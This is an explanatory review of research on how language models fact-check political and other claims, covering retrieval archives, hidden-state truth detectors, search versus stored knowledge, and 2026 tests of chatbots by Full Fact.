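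To build the archive, DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise each PolitiFact article in a paragraph, then added the verdict in brackets at the end. An embedding model made the 24,451 usable summaries searchable by meaning. For each test claim, the program searched the archive using the speaker's name, the word "claimed" and the statement. It then gave the language model the three, six or nine closest summaries and told it to abstain if they were not relevant.

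### What search, reasoning and the archive added

The table shows macro F1 with and without six summaries from the archive.

| Model | Type | Without archive | With archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Standard | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Standard | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | Standard | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Standard | 0.25 | 0.87 |
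| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Standard | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning and search | 0.25 | 0.88 |
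| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Choosing labels at random would score about 0.16 on these claims. Without evidence, the two smallest Llama models did no better than that, and the other standard models did only a little better.

Reasoning made little difference. Although o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini scored only 0.01 higher than GPT-4o, and Gemini Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than ordinary Flash. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports an average gain of 0.06, but that figure leaves out the Gemini decline. The average across all four comparisons is 0.04.

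Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, while both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. Gemini Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking never included one. The prompt didn't ask for links, so the models may have found sources without citing them, but their lower scores suggest that they didn't make good use of anything they found.

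The archive helped every model, and the number of summaries (three, six or nine) made little difference. The best standard model scored 0.90, and GPT-4o Search reached 0.92 with both the archive and the web.

### Why the gain sounds larger as a percentage

DeVerna and colleagues report that the archive raised macro F1 by 233% on average. They calculated each percentage as

increase = (score with archive − score without) / score without × 100.

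The same gain is a larger percentage when the starting score is lower. Llama 3.2 11B rose from 0.15 to 0.64, a gain of 0.49, or 336% using unrounded scores. The o1 model gained more, rising 0.53 from 0.38 to 0.91, but this was only a 142% increase because it started higher. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 173% but was still wrong about most of the claims.

The 233% is an average of 35 such percentages. Each standard model counts three times, once for each number of summaries, while the reasoning and search models count once. With six summaries, the average score of the 17 set-ups in the table rose by 0.53, from 0.30 to 0.83, a gain of about 175%. The improvement is very large by any of these measures, but readers can't tell from "233%" alone whether the final score was 0.38 or 0.91.

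### Which sources the models cited

Without the archive, about 64% of GPT-4o Search's answers and 63% of GPT-4o mini Search's contained at least one link. Links led to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim in 46% and 44% of all answers, respectively, or about 70% of the answers that contained a link. With the archive, the share of GPT-4o Search's answers that linked to that article rose to 59%.

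Finding that article does not explain all of the benefit of web search. GPT-4o Search was right about 77% of the claims. Even if every answer that linked to the matching article was right, at least 57% of its other answers must have been right too, compared with 27% for GPT-4o without search. Some of those answers may have used the article without linking to it, or used another site's report of the verdict. Others may have come from comparing the claim with evidence.

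The models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government websites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also among the top sources. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

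DeVerna and colleagues also found that the sources leaned left, even when they excluded PolitiFact. Their measure runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, to +1, for one that only Republicans shared. PolitiFact scored about −0.3. Because the score depends on who shares a site, not on its contents, a site of neutral government statistics would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats shared it.

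The paper's introduction calls the lean a strong liberal bias, but its discussion is more careful about the cause. The models or their search engines may favour sites with left-leaning audiences, or highly rated sources may tend to have such audiences. Comparing the cited sites with other credible pages on the same claims could help separate these explanations. Whatever its cause, the lean could make conservative users trust the tool less, even if it changed no verdicts.

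### The archive contained the answers

We can learn little from the best scores about how well the models weigh evidence, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary of the article about the test claim was among the three closest for 96% of claims and among the six closest for 98%. It usually ranked first. A model only had to identify the summary about the same claim and copy its verdict.

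A model that copied perfectly from six summaries would have reached an accuracy of 98%, while DeepSeek-V3 reached 85%. Its precision was 0.97, so the labels it gave were nearly always right, and much of the shortfall must have come from abstaining. GPT-4o Search with the archive identified only 64% of the claims rated "pants on fire", compared with at least 93% for every other label. The search also found the matching summary less often for "pants on fire" claims.

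DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited more by access to the right information than by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the information included the answer. Deleting the bracketed label would not have been enough to fix this, since the prompt for the summaries gave GPT-3.5 the verdict and asked for the article's main conclusion. A useful comparison would have been a program that copies the label of the closest summary without reading the claim. If it had scored close to 0.90, the language models would have added almost nothing.

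### Old claims and new ones

Finding an existing fact-check is still useful, because journalists who don't have to recheck a repeated claim have more time for new ones. *That is a Known Lie* (2020) treats this as a ranking task. Given a claim, a program has to rank the matching claim first among 16,636 that PolitiFact has already checked. A second version of the task matches tweets to claims on Snopes.

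The tweets are a more realistic test, because fact-checkers usually rewrite a claim so that it is clear without its context. DeVerna and colleagues searched with the statement as PolitiFact published it, and GPT-3.5 wrote the matching summary from an article about that exact statement. Their 98% is therefore probably higher than a system would achieve with posts as people write them.

A new claim has no entry in the archive. Putta and colleagues searched for earlier fact-checks of AVeriTeC claims and found one for 15.8% of them. If an archive covered the same share of incoming claims, and GPT-4o matched its PolitiFact accuracy of 86% with the summaries and 27% with no evidence, the model would be right about 36% of all the claims. This is only an illustration, because the two collections differ, but it shows how much the result depends on coverage.

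The archive returns the closest summaries even if none matches the claim, and each comes with a verdict. A politician might repeat an old claim with a new figure, or use the same words in a different year, as George Osborne could have done with his statement that incomes were rising. A model that copies the old verdict could then be wrong.

A good system would abstain in these cases. DeVerna and colleagues found that the models often gave a verdict when the matching summary was missing and abstained when it was there. But only about 120 of the 6,137 claims lacked a match among the six closest summaries, so the test was small. Removing the matching summary for every claim would show much more clearly how the models handle new claims.

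### Removing the fact-checker's conclusions

Two other projects used PolitiFact's articles as evidence but tried to remove the conclusions. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) created the Politi-Fact-Only dataset in *Recon, Answer, Verify*. Three annotators deleted statements of the verdict and the journalists' commentary from the articles on 3,000 claims, which took 20 to 25 minutes per article. They dropped 18 claims because the remaining text was not enough to reach a verdict.

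One claim was that a photograph showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators removed a sentence from the fact-check article that said people were mischaracterising an old picture. The article also reported that a photographer had taken it in Fort Worth, Texas, in February 2021, the kind of fact Shukla and colleagues wanted to keep. A model given only such facts has to infer that the two places conflict.

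The dataset merges "pants on fire" with "false", leaving five labels with about 600 claims each. The table shows the macro F1 of three small models before and after the deletions.

| Model | Original article | Commentary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

Random guessing would score about 0.20, so Llama and Gemma lost essentially all their ability to judge the claims. Shukla and colleagues report an average macro F1 drop of 22%, but the drop in their results is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 22% figure matches the drop in micro F1, which equals accuracy when every claim gets one label.

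Part of the drop may come from the choice of prompt. Shukla and colleagues tried seven wordings on the original articles and kept the one that worked best. Llama's score ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 across the seven, so a different wording might have worked better on the shorter texts.

Removing the commentary also left a possible clue to the verdict in the length of the text. It cut 25% of the average article on a false claim and 10% of the average article on a true one. The remaining evidence averaged 590 tokens (words or parts of words) for false claims and 860 for half-true ones. A model trained on the dataset could learn to use this difference, although the three models in the table were not trained on it.

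Shukla and colleagues then tested a system in which one model writes questions about the claim, another answers them from the article and a third gives the verdict. With Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 0.45 on the original articles and 0.38 after the deletions. The drop is smaller partly because the model that gives the verdict receives only the questions and answers, so less of the commentary reaches it.

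They also ran the system with answers from Llama's stored knowledge instead of the article. It scored 0.26 on the edited dataset and 0.22 on the original, although the evidence affected neither score. Since a difference of 0.04 can arise without any effect from the evidence, the drop from 0.45 to 0.38 is hard to interpret. The gain from 0.26 to 0.38 more strongly suggests that the facts in the articles helped.

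### Reusing the facts in an article

Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, automatically extracted evidence for a resource called PrimeFacts. They collected 13,106 PolitiFact articles and removed sentences that state the verdict. Journalists usually link to the source of an important fact, so the researchers started with the 49,718 links to sources that the articles also list by name.

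They compared three kinds of evidence. The first was each linked sentence as the journalist wrote it. For the second, a language model rewrote the sentence to make sense on its own, for example by changing "He took office in 2019" to say that Volodymyr Zelenskyy became president of Ukraine in May 2019. For the third, the model read the whole article and extracted self-contained facts, called premises, with or without links. It could extract no more premises than the article had linked sentences.

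| Model | Labels | Linked sentences | Rewritten sentences | Extracted premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Two | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | Two | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Two | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | Five | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | Five | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Five | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Sahitaj and colleagues report that their evidence raised macro F1 by 0.10 to 0.20. This figure compares extracted premises with linked sentences in the tests with two labels, which leave out half-true claims. Across all six of their models, the gains from using premises ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 in those tests and from 0.04 to 0.14 with all five labels. The models never judged the claims without evidence, so these figures don't measure how much having evidence helps compared with having none.

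Extracted premises may do better partly because the model that selects them is given the journalist's whole argument. It can pick the facts that settle the question, and some of its premises closely resemble the claim. Two annotators found no verdicts in a sample of 100 extracted premises and 100 rewritten sentences, so explicit leaks of the verdict are probably rare. But the selection still depends on work the journalist did after the claim appeared.

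Sahitaj and colleagues hope that evidence from one article will help to check other claims. To test this, they searched all the evidence using each claim as the query. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so a relevant result in second place scored 0.5, and then averaged the scores over all claims. Linked sentences scored 0.43, rewritten ones up to 0.59 and extracted premises up to 0.88. However, a result counted as relevant only if it came from the claim's own article. Like DeVerna and colleagues' archive, the test shows that a program can find the article about a known claim, but not whether the facts in that article help to check a different claim.

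The three projects all tested large Llama models, which allows a rough comparison.

| Evidence | Model | Labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3.2 90B | Six | 0.20 |
| Six summaries with verdicts | Llama 3.2 90B | Six | 0.84 |
| Article without commentary | Llama 3.1 70B | Five | 0.38 |
| Linked sentences | Llama 3.3 70B | Five | 0.28 |
| Extracted premises | Llama 3.3 70B | Five | 0.42 |

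Differences in the claims and prompts are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.84 and 0.42, especially since choosing among six labels is harder than choosing among five. Much of the archive's benefit probably came from its verdicts. A model that has the journalist's facts but must draw its own conclusion still often disagrees with PolitiFact's exact rating. People do better but also disagree at times. On a sample of 200 claims from Politi-Fact-Only, Shukla and colleagues found a kappa of 0.71 for agreement among three annotators and PolitiFact's own rating.

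### Newer models

DeVerna and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2026, though several newer tests cover parts of it.

PolitiFact claims are still hard to judge without evidence. In the October 2026 test by AlDahoul and Zaki, balanced accuracy on true-or-false verdicts ranged from 62% for GPT-5.4 mini to 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 (63%) labeled more than two thirds of the true claims false. Choosing between these two labels is much easier than choosing among six.

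Web search now helps a Gemini model too. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,578 true and false claims about politics and finance, in five languages. The claims were drawn from 2025 Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to posts on X.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
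| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Always answering "true" would score 0.39, so GPT-5-nano's score before its large gain from search required no knowledge. The effect of reasoning was again uneven, helping two of these models but not Gemini. Singh and colleagues also gave the models the links from the volunteers' notes and report that steering the search towards those sources improved verdicts. This curated retrieval supplies chosen sources without an official rating, though some of the linked pages may themselves be fact-checks.

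*Althea* (2026) includes a comparison on only ten claims, all of which fact-checkers had already examined. ChatGPT with GPT-5 got all ten right, Google's AI Mode nine and Perplexity eight. Ordinary Google search results pointed to the right verdict for eight, so a user could often have found the answer without a language model.

Search made far less difference in *WildSEEK* (2026), which covers questions people ask when looking for information. It raised GPT-5.4's factuality score by 0.006 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.026. GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources and Gemini 3.1 the smallest.

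## Checking claims from a language model's stored knowledge

The best argument against retrieval is that a large language model's training text already contains much of what a search would find, including encyclopedias, news archives and often the fact-checks themselves. Searching for the capital of Australia, for example, takes time and adds nothing. Searching can also reduce accuracy. In the test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 was right less than half as often with poor evidence as with none.

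In March 2026, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this argument by comparing 18 methods on nine datasets with a total of 52,668 claims, using three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). All but one method, which used search, scored each claim from its text and the model's stored knowledge. A detector that works without search could also check a model's statements as it writes them or reward accuracy during training, where searching the web for every sentence would be too slow.

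### How INTRA reads a model's internal activity

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, instead of the model's answer. Earlier research had found that hidden states sometimes encode the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one.

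INTRA presents the claim as if it were the model's own reply to the instruction "Generate true statement". The model processes the text once and writes nothing. For each middle layer l, INTRA then combines the hidden states of all the tokens into one list of numbers:

hₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ hₗ,ᵢ, with αₗ,ᵢ = exp(θ · hₗ,ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ · hₗ,ₖ).

Here hₗ,ᵢ is the hidden state of token i, and θ is a list of numbers learned in training. The product θ · hₗ,ᵢ measures how useful the token is for judging the claim. If three tokens scored 0, 0 and 2, they would get weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the third would contribute most to the combined list.

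A linear classifier with learned weights W turns each layer's list into a probability that the claim is true:

pₗ = σ(W · hₗ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The layers' probabilities are not directly comparable, since one layer might rarely go above 0.6 and another might often reach 0.9. A step called quantile normalisation, q, puts them on a common scale according to how high each one is for its own layer. A regression then combines them into the final score:

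INTRA score = b + Σₗ βₗ q(pₗ).

The weights βₗ and the constant b are fitted on a different part of the training data from θ and W, so the regression learns how much weight to give each layer from claims that the layer classifiers were not trained on.

For Llama, the sum covers layers 11 to 22. This range gave an average ROC-AUC of 77.7, compared with 65.3 for layers 0 to 8, 68.0 for layers 24 to 32 and 74.4 for layer 16 alone. Layers 13 to 19 did slightly better, at 77.9, so the reported result does not depend on choosing the best range for the test data.

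### What the averages hide

INTRA had the highest average of the methods that used the small models without search. The table compares it with asking the same models directly, with and without five Google search snippets. The last column leaves out PopQA, a set of claims about people, places and works, because INTRA was trained on other PopQA claims.

| Method | Llama | Ministral | Phi-4-mini | Average | Average without PopQA |
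|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Asking the model | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| Asking with five snippets | 77.7 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

GPT-4.1, a much larger model, averaged 84.0 without search. On average, therefore, a large store of knowledge helped more than giving a small model search results.

INTRA tied with search on Llama but was 5 to 7 points behind it on Ministral and Phi-4-mini. Its lead over simply asking the model also depends on the PopQA dataset. On the other eight datasets, INTRA did better than simply asking the model on Llama, but worse on Ministral and Phi-4-mini.

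The comparison probably undervalues both methods that ask the model. Both prompt it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and if that answer was the only score, all claims with the same answer would tie. INTRA's finer scale lets it rank those claims, which can raise its ROC-AUC. The search method was also basic, with a small model reading only snippets. The AVeriTeC systems that wrote questions, ranked passages and read long extracts from web pages used search much more thoroughly.

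INTRA's clearest advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, it took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for asking the model and 950 for asking it with search snippets. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe INTRA as about 20 times faster than search, though these times make it 17 times faster. On the same processor, INTRA could score a typical weekday's sentences from Full Fact in about five hours, while the search method would take more than three and a half days.

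### Template claims and real ones

The results for individual datasets show where stored knowledge is enough. These are the ROC-AUC scores for Llama, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

| Claims | INTRA | Llama asked | Llama with snippets | GPT-4.1 asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Companies | 93.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| PopQA | 89.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
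| CounterFact (template facts) | 79.1 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| Common Claims (written by GPT-3) | 75.0 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
| WildHallucinations (long answers, obscure topics) | 73.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| UHead (long answers, popular topics) | 66.4 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 66.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact (25 languages) | 57.1 | 51.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

The cities dataset contains statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", with one true and one false version for each city. As with the Eiffel Tower example, phrasing alone can't distinguish them, so INTRA's score of 99.0 must come mainly from facts about cities that Llama learned in training. Stored knowledge is outside information that someone collected earlier, so the score is not evidence that a claim's wording reveals whether it is true.

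The snippets did not help Llama on the first seven datasets, but they raised its score on journalist-checked claims by 11.5 points in AVeriTeC and 21.4 in X-Fact. With the snippets, Llama beat the much larger GPT-4.1 on X-Fact by more than 10 points. INTRA was weak on both datasets. With Ministral and Phi-4-mini, it scored about 56 on AVeriTeC, not far above guessing.

Search may help with these claims partly by finding answers that were already published. Both datasets contain claims that professionals had already checked, and Vazhentsev and colleagues describe no step that removes fact-checking websites or later pages from the search results. The AVeriTeC scores are less certain than the others because they cover only 349 claims.

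Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and INTRA did best in every group, including the least viewed. Judging a claim by the probability the model assigns to its wording worked better for popular subjects than for obscure ones, and failed for the rarest.

The PopQA claims are Llama's own answers to questions, rewritten as statements, so many of the false ones are probably bad guesses. INTRA may have learned to recognise the internal signs of a guess, so its result does not show that Llama knew the facts about obscure people. Recognising guesses would be useful for checking a model's own output, but it would help less with a politician's false claim, which was not the model's guess.

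The language model Llama 3.1 70B also supplied the labels for WildHallucinations, which makes up 69% of all the claims tested. It compared each claim with the evidence and decided whether the claim was true. The labels therefore include its mistakes, and a smaller model from the same family might make some of the same ones.

Every method that relied on stored knowledge had difficulty with languages other than English. Only five of X-Fact's 25 languages had enough claims for separate results. INTRA was best in Georgian, with a ROC-AUC of 64, and other methods were best in Indonesian, Romanian, Tamil and Portuguese. The best scores in these five languages ranged from 59 to 71. When asked directly, the models refused or failed to judge up to 58% of non-English claims.

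### When evidence makes verdicts worse

Results are similarly mixed for GPT-5.4, a newer and stronger model. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested it with and without its built-in web search. They also tested Qwen3-8B with and without a search tool that blocked fact-checking websites and pages published after the claim. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Claims | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with search | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with search |
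|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 53.4% | 77.0% | 48.0% | 57.8% |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers and dates) | 44.1% | 65.2% | 35.5% | 49.9% |
| ClaimPlus (claims from 2023 to 2025) | 51.3% | 66.9% | 33.8% | 55.0% |
| SciFact (science) | 79.3% | 79.3% | 52.7% | 68.6% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 48.6% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| HealthFC (health) | 61.5% | 55.9% | 40.5% | 30.0% |

Some of GPT-5.4's gains may come from finding published fact-checks, since its built-in search did not have the restrictions placed on Qwen3-8B's search. Qwen3-8B gained on the same kinds of real-world claims with those restrictions in place, so search helped even without published fact-checks. Without search, GPT-5.4's accuracy on AVeriTeC was lower than the 61.0% it would have got by always answering "refuted".

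Search led both models to give definite verdicts on too many health claims. Medical experts had labelled 423 of the 750 claims "not enough information". GPT-5.4 gave 60% of these the same label without search but only 46% with it, and Qwen3-8B fell from 35% to 15%. A search for a health claim usually finds pages that discuss it, but those pages may not contain good evidence for or against it.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle and three colleagues tested five open-weight models on claims labeled either supported or refuted. Given only the claim, the models got 53% to 64% right on HoVer, 61% to 64% on FEVEROUS and 72% to 83% on Climate-FEVER. On Climate-FEVER, always choosing the more common label would score about 72%. Supplying only the correct evidence raised accuracy by 1 to 20 points, with the largest gains on FEVEROUS, but even correct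 evidence can fail to help if irrelevant text surrounds it.

The researchers then hid the evidence in text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested four total lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and placed the evidence at 11 points. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end. The table shows the results for FEVEROUS, and the last column gives each model's lowest and highest scores across the four lengths when the evidence was in the middle.

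| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence | Evidence in the middle of other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 46–53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 52–63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 81% | 55–69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 71–83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 76–83% |

The three smaller models sometimes did worse with the correct evidence somewhere in the prompt than with no evidence. The two larger models always did better with the evidence on FEVEROUS, but a large model could still do worse on Climate-FEVER, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 83% with the claim alone and 44% when the evidence came four fifths of the way through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens.

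An unrelated page, such as one about llamas, is an artificial distraction. Real search results tend to concern the claim's subject, which could make them easier to use or more misleading. Either way, a system should put its best evidence first or last and leave out passages that are irrelevant to the claim.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

If search helps with some claims and hurts with others, a system could search only when it needs to. This requires a good estimate of whether the model already knows the answer. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, base theirs on two measurements. The first is how strongly the model prefers one verdict:

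certainty = | P(true) − P(false) |.

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.55 and "false" 0.40, its certainty is the difference, 0.15. If its two most probable next words express the same verdict, the certainty is set to 1.

The other measurement tests whether the model's explanations are stable. The model explains the claim once on the assumption that it is true and again on the assumption that it is false, producing several explanations each time. A separate program estimates how likely each explanation from one set is to contradict each one from the other. Then

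consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction.

A model that has stored the name of Australia's capital should answer Canberra whether it is prompted to assume that the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true or false, so its consistency is high. A model that has not stored this fact is more likely to generate text supporting whichever assumption it was given.

The system, called PCC, chooses what to do by comparing both measurements with fixed thresholds.

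| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer without searching |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Ask the model what information is missing and search for that |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

The main baseline was FIRE, which prompts the model to rate its confidence and searches if the rating is too low. With GPT-4o on HoVer, PCC raised the F1 score from 0.39 to 0.52 for true claims and from 0.66 to 0.76 for false ones. On SciFact, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72 for true claims and from 0.58 to 0.62 for false ones. The samples contained only 190 and 187 claims, so the SciFact gains could easily be due to chance. The scores don't measure how many searches PCC saved.

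PCC's estimates of its own accuracy were better than the models' stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but they were still far off. For GPT-4o on HoVer, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy fell from 40 percentage points to 30. The paper describes the combined measure as consistently the most accurate, but consistency alone gave a smaller gap in nine of the 15 cases. PCC also requires the probabilities of individual words, which some commercial models don't provide, and its thresholds may not suit other models or subjects.

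In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide for itself whether to search for evidence when checking long answers written by language models. The model groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each one. If it is highly confident about the whole group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of what it found and reuses that summary for related claims.

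The Qwen3-8B version made 3.14 searches per answer, about 80% fewer than the lowest figure among the search systems it was compared with. It also had a higher macro F1 than any of them on both test sets. Part of the reduction in searches came from grouping and reusing evidence. On one test set, removing the confidence rule increased the number of searches from 4.10 to 7.65 and lowered macro F1 from 0.74 to 0.72.

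On the other set, the system correctly judged 85.1% of the claims it rated high-confidence, 67.3% of those it rated medium and 80.4% of those it rated low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims lead to broad searches that miss the crucial detail. For instance, pages about Einstein mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes it easy to misjudge a claim about the year he won.

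General-purpose models without search accepted far too many unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of them in one test set and 42% in the other. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, but a system that searches only when such a model does not accept a claim would miss many claims that need evidence.

Models can also fail to search when a question clearly requires it. In *Look It Up* (2025), every question in one set required current information. The models searched for between 87.5% and 93.9% of these questions and tried to answer the rest from memory, which could not contain the answers.

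Deciding whether to search again is a separate problem that more elaborate methods have not clearly solved. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with systems that judged whether the evidence was sufficient, planned questions or chose their own search tools. With small collections of relevant evidence, these systems made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. Accuracy after a single search was 17 to 29 points lower with full collections than with small ones, and none of the more complex systems recovered the loss.

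### What stored knowledge cannot supply

A model's stored knowledge stops at the end of its training data. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on later ones. The drop was smaller in *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation. GPT-4o scored 78% on 70 items from before November 2023 and 71% on 70 later ones, a difference of five items that could be due to chance.

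The size of the drop depends on what the new claims are about. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that a model could check some claims published after its training ended, either because they concerned historical events or established policies, or because it could work out the answer from older facts. A test of recently published claims can therefore overstate how well a model handles recent events.

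A model that gives no verdict when it lacks the relevant information may leave many claims unchecked. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models judged 61,514 claims in several languages without search. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. If that accuracy covers only the claims it judged, it got about 42% of the full set right. Unaided models also did poorly on PolitiFact's six-point scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*.

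Stored knowledge also comes without a source that a reader can inspect. INTRA might give a claim about household income a truth score of 0.2, but a journalist could not tell from that number which figures were wrong, what period they covered or who published them. A model can write an explanation from memory, but someone still has to find a document that confirms it before a verdict is published, so skipping retrieval may only leave the search to the journalist. Skipping it is more useful when sorting large numbers of claims, because people can then look for evidence on the ones with low scores.

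## Search-connected chatbots on claims in circulation: the 2026 tests

Web search lets a chatbot look up events after its training ended. But when a false claim is new, every page that mentions it may be repeating it. Several organisations tested chatbots in 2026 on claims that people were sharing. Some found dozens of serious errors and others got better results than they expected, largely because they ran different kinds of test.

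### Asking before and after the fact-check

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims just before publishing its own articles about them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and sent it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Staff asked again once the article was online. Full Fact's August 2026 analysis lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and 6 after.

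Each entry in the list covers one question, and several models could get the same question wrong. If each model named in an entry counts as one wrong answer, there are 60 wrong answers before publication and 7 after.

| Model | Wrong answers before the article | Wrong answers after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
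| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

The analysis doesn't report how many questions were asked or how many answers were right, so these figures are not error rates. If every model received the same questions, Grok made at least twice as many errors as any other model before publication. Bobek and colleagues found that people often ask Grok to check posts on X.

Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or video. Three models accepted a fake picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added that it matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted in October 2024, down to the name of the street. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

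OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This is a fair criticism of the test, because a model that can't open a link has only the question and its search results, and may fail on a picture it would have recognised as fake if given the file. But it could then reply that it can't see the picture, which is a much better answer than naming a street in Tel Aviv.

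OpenAI and Google also complained that Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, which may behave differently from the apps most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Two of them were a generation old, but Full Fact described Gemini 3.1 Pro as part of Google's latest generation. Google said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them on the Gemini website. Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks of the claims were available, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini handles a claim that nobody has checked.

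### One picture over time

Full Fact's fact-check of an AI-generated image of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, changed some chatbots' answers but not others. Before it was published, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all said the image was real. Afterwards, Grok and one Gemini model drew on the fact-check and said it was not, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to call it real.

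Publishing a fact-check therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. The chatbot has to run a search, the search has to return the article, and the model has to match the article to the picture the user is asking about. That match can be difficult when the user supplies only a link or a vague description.

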